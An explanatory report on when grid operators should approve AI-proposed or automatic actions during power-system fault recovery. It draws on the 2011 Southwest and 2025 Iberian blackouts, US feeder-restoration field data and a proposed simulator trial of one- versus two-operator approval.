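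AI could add new kinds of automatic action. In *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to act in roughly the first ten seconds after a line fails, before operators would normally issue new dispatch commands. It adjusts devices that change how easily certain lines carry current. On a simplified model of the UK grid, it reduced frequency fluctuations by 53 per cent on average across 105 single-line faults. It mostly left minor faults alone, though it made one slightly worse.

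No operator could approve those adjustments in time, but people can still decide where the controller may act. Park and colleagues found that devices on five of the 114 lines achieved most of the benefit. A grid company could therefore review those five locations thoroughly and give the AI no control over the other lines. It would also have to set the largest permitted adjustment and the conditions in which the controller must switch itself off. The controller is not ready for such use because the researchers did not test it with several faults at once or with a connection to real dispatch systems.

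Operators can also approve an automatic action during an emergency, as long as they do so before the outage it is meant for. Take the city from the first example, whose three lines have an emergency limit of 400 MW each. One has tripped, and the operators have reduced the transfer to 800 MW, so the other two are exactly at their limit. If another line trips, the last one will have to carry all 800 MW. An automatic scheme would then have to shed:

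load to shed = transfer − 400 MW = 400 MW

The operators can prepare this while both lines are still in service. They have up to 30 minutes to restore N-1 security, which is enough for two people to check separately which customers would lose power and whether hospitals are among them. Once both have approved, the scheme is armed, and it acts without further confirmation if the next line fails. Any delay from the second check then comes in the minutes before an outage, when it does less harm than in the seconds after.

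They should approve the formula, with a cap, rather than a fixed number. If the transfer falls to 600 MW later in the evening, only 200 MW has to be cut, and a scheme fixed at 400 MW would cut off twice as many customers as necessary. The approval should end when the first line returns to service or the operators change the layout of the grid. Because a single faulty signal could black out part of the city for no reason, the trigger could require both an open breaker and a sudden rise in current on the remaining line.

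If a setting approved in advance is wrong, the automatic system repeats the mistake every time the triggering conditions occur. Operators also have to know the settings. According to E.ON Netz, the operators at Landesbergen in 2006 did not know about the neighbouring company's lower relay limit. Operators' screens therefore need to show which automatic actions are armed, including those a neighbouring company controls, what will trigger them and how much load they will cut.

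## Confirmation during fault recovery

Once automatic systems have stopped a failure from spreading, operators have to find the damage and restore power to customers. Recovery steps take anywhere from seconds to most of a day, so a two-minute check that is harmless at one step can be too slow at another.

### Five recovery steps

A feeder is a distribution line that runs from a substation to its customers. Suppose switches S1 and S2 divide a feeder into three sections, and a normally open tie switch connects its far end to a neighbouring feeder. When a tree falls on the middle section, the breaker at the substation opens and all three sections lose power.

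The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) describes systems that handle such faults automatically. Sensors along the line measure the current. The sensor at S1 registers a surge and the one at S2 does not, so the fault lies between them. The system opens both switches to isolate the middle section. It then closes the breaker to restore the first section and the tie switch to restore the third from the neighbouring feeder. Customers in the middle section wait for a repair crew.

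If someone closes the tie switch before S2 is open, the neighbouring feeder supplies current to the fault. That feeder's breaker then trips, and its customers lose power too.

After a transmission fault, operators must also relieve overloads on the lines still in service, and after a blackout they must rebuild the grid from a few working power plants. The table applies the earlier approval rule to each step. It lists what an AI tool could propose, not what existing tools do, and nobody has tested these assignments.

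| Step | Possible AI proposal | What a wrong command can do | Time | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the fault | The section most likely to contain it | Nothing directly, but a wrong location misleads every later step | Under a minute with sensors, much longer on foot | None, because no equipment moves |
| Isolate it | Switches to open on each side | Leave the fault connected or cut off healthy customers | Under a minute to several minutes | None within tested limits, otherwise one |
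| Relieve overloads | Redispatch, switching or load shedding | Overload another line and extend the cascade | Minutes, and at most 30 to restore N-1 security | Two for far-reaching switching if time allows, one for urgent load shedding |
| Reconnect healthy sections | Tie switches to close | Energise the fault or overload the neighbouring feeder | Minutes, while customers wait | None within tested limits, one near a limit, two if a crew may be on the line |
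| Rebuild from a blackout | The order in which to start plants, energise lines and add load | Lose a restored part of the grid | Hours | Two for steps that could lose it, one for the rest |

A wrong fault location can do a lot of damage later. If the sensor at S1 has failed, the software detects no surge there and places the fault in the first section. It then proposes isolating that section and supplying the other two from the neighbouring feeder, which would energise the fallen tree. A second operator who reads the same sensor will agree with the proposal, but checking where customers have reported a tree on the line will reveal the error.

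Delay can also make a safe proposal unsafe. Suppose a neighbouring feeder carries 280 A, has a limit of 400 A, and would take over a section that drew 90 A before the fault. The total would be 370 A, which is within the limit. But if the section has been without power for two hours in winter, its heaters all start together when supply returns, and it might draw 135 A. The total would then be 415 A, which exceeds the limit. The systems at Pepco Holdings, a group of grid companies around Washington, D.C., use the load from before the fault in their calculations. This is reasonable for software that acts within a minute, but an operator who approves the same transfer much later needs a new load estimate.

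Rebuilding from a blackout starts with islands, parts of the grid that run separately from the rest. Some begin with a black start, in which a power plant starts without any outside supply. When operators connect more customers, the island's frequency falls until its generators respond:

lasting drop in frequency = load added / frequency response of the island

If the island's frequency response is 100 MW per hertz (Hz), adding 40 MW of load lowers the frequency from 50 to 49.6 Hz. But the AI may have based the 40 MW estimate on an ordinary sunny day, when rooftop panels supplied much of the district's demand. With the panels still off, the real load might be 110 MW, and the frequency would dip below 48.9 Hz before settling there. Automatic load shedding might then disconnect the customers again, or generators might trip and black out the whole island. A second operator could catch the error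 by asking whether the panels are generating.

If 100 restoration steps must be done in sequence and a second person's approval adds two minutes to each, the last customers to be reconnected wait an extra three hours and 20 minutes. Operators can avoid most of that delay by having two people approve a block of routine steps in advance. They would still stop for a new double approval before adding a large load or joining two islands.

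### Automatic and operator-approved restoration of feeders

Grid companies have compared automatic and operator-approved restoration in the field, although the software followed fixed rules and was not AI like the tools described earlier. The US Department of Energy collected results for 266 operations at five US companies between April 2013 and March 2014. Automatic switching typically took less than a minute, while switching could take five minutes or more when an operator had to validate the plan.

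| | Operator-approved | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Customers interrupted, estimate without the technology | 230,388 | 231,799 |
| Customers interrupted, actual | 148,917 | 104,781 |
| Reduction | 35% | 55% |
| Customer minutes lost, estimate without the technology | 15.0 million | 20.7 million |
| Customer minutes lost, actual | 7.9 million | 9.8 million |
| Reduction | 47% | 53% |

Automatic switching did much better on customers interrupted, but only slightly better on minutes lost. Part of the larger gap arises because the industry counts a customer as interrupted only if the power is off for at least five minutes. An approval that delays restoration from four minutes to six therefore adds every affected customer to the count.

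In a hypothetical fault that cuts off 2,000 customers, the 800 on the damaged section wait 90 minutes for a repair. Switching can restore the other 1,200 sooner.

| Healthy sections restored after | Customers interrupted | Reduction | Minutes lost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes (no switching) | 2,000 | – | 180,000 | – |
| 1 minute (automatic) | 800 | 60% | 73,200 | 59% |
| 4 minutes (one quick approval) | 800 | 60% | 76,800 | 57% |
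| 7 minutes (two approvals in turn) | 2,000 | None | 80,400 | 55% |

The second approval eliminates the whole benefit of switching under the first measure and reduces it by two percentage points under the second. Many US states tie companies' income to such statistics, so the companies have a financial reason to drop approvals even where the extra three minutes matter little to customers.

The field results can't show how much of the difference approval itself caused. The U.S. Department of Energy describes no adjustment for differences between the companies. Only one of the five, CenterPoint Energy in Houston, required operators to validate plans throughout, so the comparison is partly between Houston and other places. Pepco Holdings ran automatic systems and had installed them on its worst-performing feeders. The outages also differed. Without the technology, the average interrupted customer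 would have waited about 65 minutes in the operator-approved group and 89 in the automatic group.

The baseline is also an estimate. The U.S. Department of Energy gives overall savings of about 270,000 customers and 38 million minutes, but the figures in the breakdown add up to about 208,000 customers and 18 million minutes. Either the overall savings include other outages or one set of figures is wrong. There seems to be no later public comparison of the two modes on this scale, so the results are best treated as a record of the technology's early stage.

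NSTAR, a grid company in Massachusetts, could have provided a fairer test. It had 166 groups of switches that could run in three modes. Operators could work out the restoration steps themselves, validate steps that software had worked out by simulation, or let the software act alone. NSTAR tested all 166 groups with operator validation before letting the software act alone in 2013. Comparing the same feeders before and after that change would have removed most of the differences between companies, but the published tables sort outages by type of switching, not by company.

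NSTAR's approach is still a good model for introducing AI. During the approval stage, a company can record how often operators reject or correct a proposal, and use that record to decide which feeders are ready for automatic operation. CenterPoint similarly planned to fully automate a limited number of feeders first. But the record provides little evidence about rare conditions, such as a storm that damages both the feeder and the radio network. At NSTAR, gaps in radio coverage prevented the system from completing some tasks.

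Some designs have no single step for operators to approve. *Operation Control Protocols in Power Distribution Grids* (Abd Alrahman and Vieira, 2018) proposes a protocol in which substations find a fault by passing messages to one another, without a control centre. A "Locate" message travels down the branches that have lost power, one level at a time, until it reaches the fault. A "Recover" message then travels back up. A substation can draw power from a neighbour only if both meet set conditions, which can include spare capacity at the neighbour.

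Here people have to approve the protocol before anyone installs it. Abd Alrahman and Vieira generate each substation's controller from one description of the whole system, and show that the controllers together behave as that description specifies. Two engineers could therefore check that one description instead of hundreds of local programs. Their check would cover the logic, but a failed sensor could still make correct controllers act on the wrong section.

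### The 2011 Southwest blackout

On 8 September 2011, the loss of a single 500-kV line started a disturbance that left about 7 million people in the southwestern United States and northern Mexico without power. The line's power flow moved to other routes, and transformers, lines and generators tripped one after another for 11 minutes. The reliability coordinator issued no directives in that time, and the grid companies took only limited action. The companies took almost 12 hours to restore power.

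By the earlier time budget, shedding load after two successive reviews would have taken six minutes, which fits within the 11 minutes available. A switching plan with the same reviews would have taken 12.5 minutes and come too late. This comparison is optimistic, because equipment was failing throughout the 11 minutes and an action near the end would have saved little. As at FirstEnergy in 2003, there was also no instruction for a second person to confirm.

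Wang and colleagues report that the grid was not N-1 secure before the line tripped, and attribute this mainly to weak operations planning and poor awareness of real-time conditions. A second person would have had a better opportunity to catch the problem by independently checking the day's plan, because they would have had hours rather than minutes. The check would have needed to test the loss of this line with a correct model of the neighbouring grids.

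Wang and colleagues also trace the disturbance to an error by a network operator, but they don't say what the error was, so it is unclear whether a second person could have caught it.

### Decisions before the Iberian collapse

Before the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, operators also had more time in the morning than in the final minutes. The table shows the main decisions and how long each came before 12:32, when voltages began their last rapid rise.

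| Time | Situation or decision | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Spanish operators decide not to replace an unavailable power plant for the rest of the day | Hours |
| 10:30 | Voltages begin to fluctuate noticeably | 2 hours |
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation | About 25 minutes |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation | About 10 minutes |
| 12:32 | Rapid rise in voltage | None |

The unavailable plant was in Andalusia, in southern Spain. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the investigators' factual findings, records that another plant replaced it overnight. In the morning, the Spanish grid company Red Eléctrica carried out security assessments and concluded that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. This decision was well suited to independent verification because it affected the whole region, there was time to check it, and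 a mistake would be hard to correct quickly, since thermal plants need time to warm up.

Red Eléctrica found out how much time when it called for more thermal plants after noon. According to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025), the fastest one needed about 90 minutes. To have it ready when the voltages began their final rise, operators would have had to order it by:

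Last Time To Decide = 12:32 − 90 minutes = 11:02

That was an hour before the first oscillation. There was easily time for a five-minute second check at 10:30, but nobody knew then that there was a deadline. Red Eléctrica also asked to reduce flows to Portugal, and the Portuguese grid company agreed to start at 12:45 at the earliest, but the collapse came at 12:33.

During the two oscillations, when power swung back and forth across the grid, the Spanish and French grid companies followed a protocol they had agreed in advance. They switched lines back in, reduced the flow from Spain to France and switched the direct-current link between the two countries to fixed-power mode. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the slides for its final report, these steps damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. A second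 operator who compared the commands with the protocol would have approved them. To object, he would have had to also check how close the voltage was to the level at which generators would disconnect.

He could not easily have answered that question. According to pv magazine's coverage of the final report, operators could not see in real time how far the generators' supply of reactive power differed from what the grid required. Reactive power is the part of the flow that raises or lowers voltage.

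The number of commands was itself a problem. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage control during the morning, mostly on shunt reactors and transmission lines. A second operator who spent five minutes checking each one would have needed more than eight hours. Over four hours, 100 actions average about one every two and a half minutes. Software that assesses grid security often runs every five or ten minutes, so operators may take several actions before they see the effect of the first.

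A second operator could have been more useful watching the combined effect of these actions than approving each one. An approval gate could support this by showing the total voltage change over the past half hour beside the effect of the next command. This is a suggestion, and EPRI notes that the public reports do not document which decision tools Red Eléctrica's operators had.

EPRI, a US research institute, is also more critical of the operators' choices than ENTSO-E is. It argues that the measures against the oscillations treated the symptoms, and that switching lines back in usually damps them less well than starting suitable generators. It asks why nobody brought hydropower plants online, since they help with oscillations on other grids. These technical points are reasonable, but the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for its review, and the investigation also examined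 how well generating companies controlled voltage.

Some recovery actions, such as connecting a shunt reactor, can become too urgent for approval. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report, explains that some reactors were out of service in the final minute because operators had disconnected them shortly before, when the oscillations temporarily lowered the voltage. The investigators recommended automatic control of the reactors. Connecting one needs a single approval when voltage is rising slowly, as in the earlier table of example commands, but there is no time for approval when generators start disconnecting within a minute. People would instead approve the voltage at which the automatic control acts. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the technology for the recommended measures already exists.

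### Rebuilding the Iberian grid

Spain began its recovery by taking power from France and Morocco, and later added black starts at some of its own plants. Portugal began with black starts at two plants and connected to Spain when it could, at 18:36. Portugal's grid was complete again at 00:22.

The 16 hours usually given for Spain is the time taken to restore the transmission grid, which was complete at about 04:00. Customers waited longer; Red Eléctrica (2025) reports that it had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by 07:00, about 18 and a half hours after the collapse. In a restoration this long, a few minutes for a second check would matter little, unless the delays added up over hundreds of steps.

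Spain organised restoration in three main areas. Several attempts to build islands from local plants failed, including those in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise these regions from neighbouring ones. Power Magazine attributes delays to black-start plants that were hard to start, solar and wind plants that operators couldn't control and that made islands unstable, and too little information about small generators. These problems resemble the earlier example of a 110-MW load that looked like 40 MW. A colleague couldn't have caught them by rereading a command, so a second approval would probably have saved an island only if the second operator had better information about local generation.

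Voice links also failed at distribution companies and power plants, though those of the transmission companies kept working. Such failures can block confirmation between companies. If an operator in Madrid wants to add load to an electrical island but can't reach the plant that holds its frequency steady, she can't learn whether the plant is ready. A second approval from a colleague beside her does not replace the plant's confirmation. Companies should decide in advance which steps they may take without contact and, where possible, keep the second operator for a black start in the same building as the first.

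The investigators recommended voice and data links that work for at least 24 hours without public telecommunications, and joint training for transmission companies, distribution companies and power plants at least every three years. The training would cover who controls the frequency, how much load to add at a time and how to join islands, because misunderstandings between companies can severely delay restoration. These exercises would also be a good place to try two-operator confirmation, since they include the telephone calls and waiting that a test in a single control room leaves out.

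### Operator errors during recovery

Research on human error in grid restoration has described the possible mistakes but has not measured how often they occur. Adams and Murchison's *Human Reliability Analysis in the Electric Grid Domain* separates planned switching from the unplanned switching that follows a fault. In planned work, operators mostly follow a procedure, so errors tend to occur when they carry it out. After a fault, they first have to work out what happened and choose a remedy, and they may have to revise both as new information arrives.

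In the example of the fallen tree, an operator could wrongly place the fault in the first section. She could find the right section but choose a neighbouring feeder that is too heavily loaded. Or she could have a sound plan but open the wrong switch. A second operator can catch the wrong switch by comparing the command with the plan. He needs the feeder loads to catch the wrong feeder, and he needs evidence other than the sensor that misled her to catch the wrong section. A rule that requires him only to confirm the command therefore covers only the error that is easiest to catch.

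Adams and Murchison propose decision trees to estimate the chance of each error, with a branch for each decision and for the conditions that make it harder. They had task descriptions from earlier research with grid companies in Vermont but had not yet done the analysis. Their work helps a company plan a simulator exercise, but it gives no error rate for one operator or for two.

Simulator training comes closer to real restoration. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes exercises at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory with operators from four grid companies. The trainer regularly asked them what had changed, what state the grid was in and what they expected next, and rated the answers from one to five. The ratings missed part of the operators' thinking because the operators tended to move quickly from the situation to a plan. One said he could restore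 the grid alone but that a line from Bonneville, a neighbouring grid company, would make it quicker. A study of two-operator approval should therefore record what each operator intends to do as well as whether both understand the situation.

The laboratory also plans to record which screens operators open after an event and compare the sequence with the best one. It uses two scores:

content accuracy = correct steps / (correct steps + extra steps + missing steps)

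order accuracy = longest series of shared steps in the right order / all shared steps

A company could apply the same scores to switching, but the simulator would also have to calculate what each mistake does to the grid. Suppose the right sequence is to open S1, open S2, close the tie switch and close the breaker. An operator who takes all four steps but closes the tie switch before opening S2 scores 100 per cent for content accuracy and 75 per cent for order accuracy, because three of the four steps are still in the right order. Yet she has energised the fault and blacked out the neighbouring feeder.

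Fallon reports no comparison of different approval rules. A course now under way includes exercises with several operators, and the laboratory has designed AI training in which staff study examples of a model's correct and incorrect classifications. The AI training could help operators recognise weak proposals, but it does not show whether they need a second person to do so.

### The missing trial

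No published trial appears to have tested whether requiring two approvals instead of one for AI-proposed recovery actions affects the size of the cascade or the time to restore supply. A simulator trial could test this if the simulated grid kept changing while operators decided, so that a late approval could lead to the loss of another line.

Crews of three certified operators would work under three rules in random order: one approval, two approvals in turn, and two separate approvals at the same time. The crew size has to stay the same under all three rules. When only one approval is required, the other two operators would be free to answer alarms and telephone calls, and that help is part of what a company gives up when it requires a second approval.

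The scenarios should include a feeder fault, a slow cascade with five to 15 minutes between outages, and a black start. Most of the AI's proposals would be good, but some would contain errors like those in this section, caused for example by a failed fault sensor or a load figure from before the outage. The second operator would have a realistic chance of catching these errors by checking other records.

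The main outcome should count errors and delays in the same unit:

energy not supplied = sum of (load disconnected × time without power)

If a crew sheds 100 MW of load for two hours and stops the cascade, 200 megawatt-hours (MWh) of demand go unserved. If it spends too long confirming and loses 400 MW for three hours, the total is 1,200 MWh. A crew that quickly approves a bad command might do just as badly. The researchers should also report lines lost, restoration time, energised faults and good proposals refused, separately for each scenario, because a rule that helps in a black start may do harm in a cascade.

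Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose one operator approves 30 per cent of bad proposals and two approve 20 per cent, roughly the rates in the earlier example with high dependence. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the trial needs about this many bad proposals under each rule:

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² = 290

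If one proposal in 10 is bad, the trial needs 2,900 proposals per rule, or more than 240 sessions of 12 proposals each. It needs more because judgements by the same crew resemble one another, but fewer if each crew works under every rule. Planting more errors would make the trial shorter but less realistic, so several grid companies would probably have to share the sessions.

Companies could run a simpler trial on distribution feeders during normal operation. They could randomly assign similar feeders running the same software to automatic restoration, restoration with one operator's approval, or restoration with two operators' approval, excluding any line where a crew might be working. They should count all time without power from the start of each outage, so that the five-minute threshold does not affect the result.
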